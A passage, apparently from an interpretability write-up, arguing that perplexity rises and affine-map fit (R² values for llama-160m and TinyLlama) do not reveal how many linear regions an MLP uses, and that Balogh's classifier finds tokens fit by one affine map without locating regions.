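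We can't infer the number of regions from a small rise in perplexity either, because the rise depends on how sensitive the later layers are to errors. This is why an affine map with an R² of 0.96 could raise llama-160m's perplexity by 76. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the affine maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, but swapping one in raised perplexity by 3 to 5 points from a base of about 20.

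For a similar reason, Balogh's classifier doesn't locate regions. It finds tokens for which one affine map, fitted to the whole data set, is good enough. Two such tokens can have thousands of neurons in different states, and the map can fit two tokens in the same region badly. Counting the different affine maps an MLP uses on text would require comparing its Jacobians from token to token.
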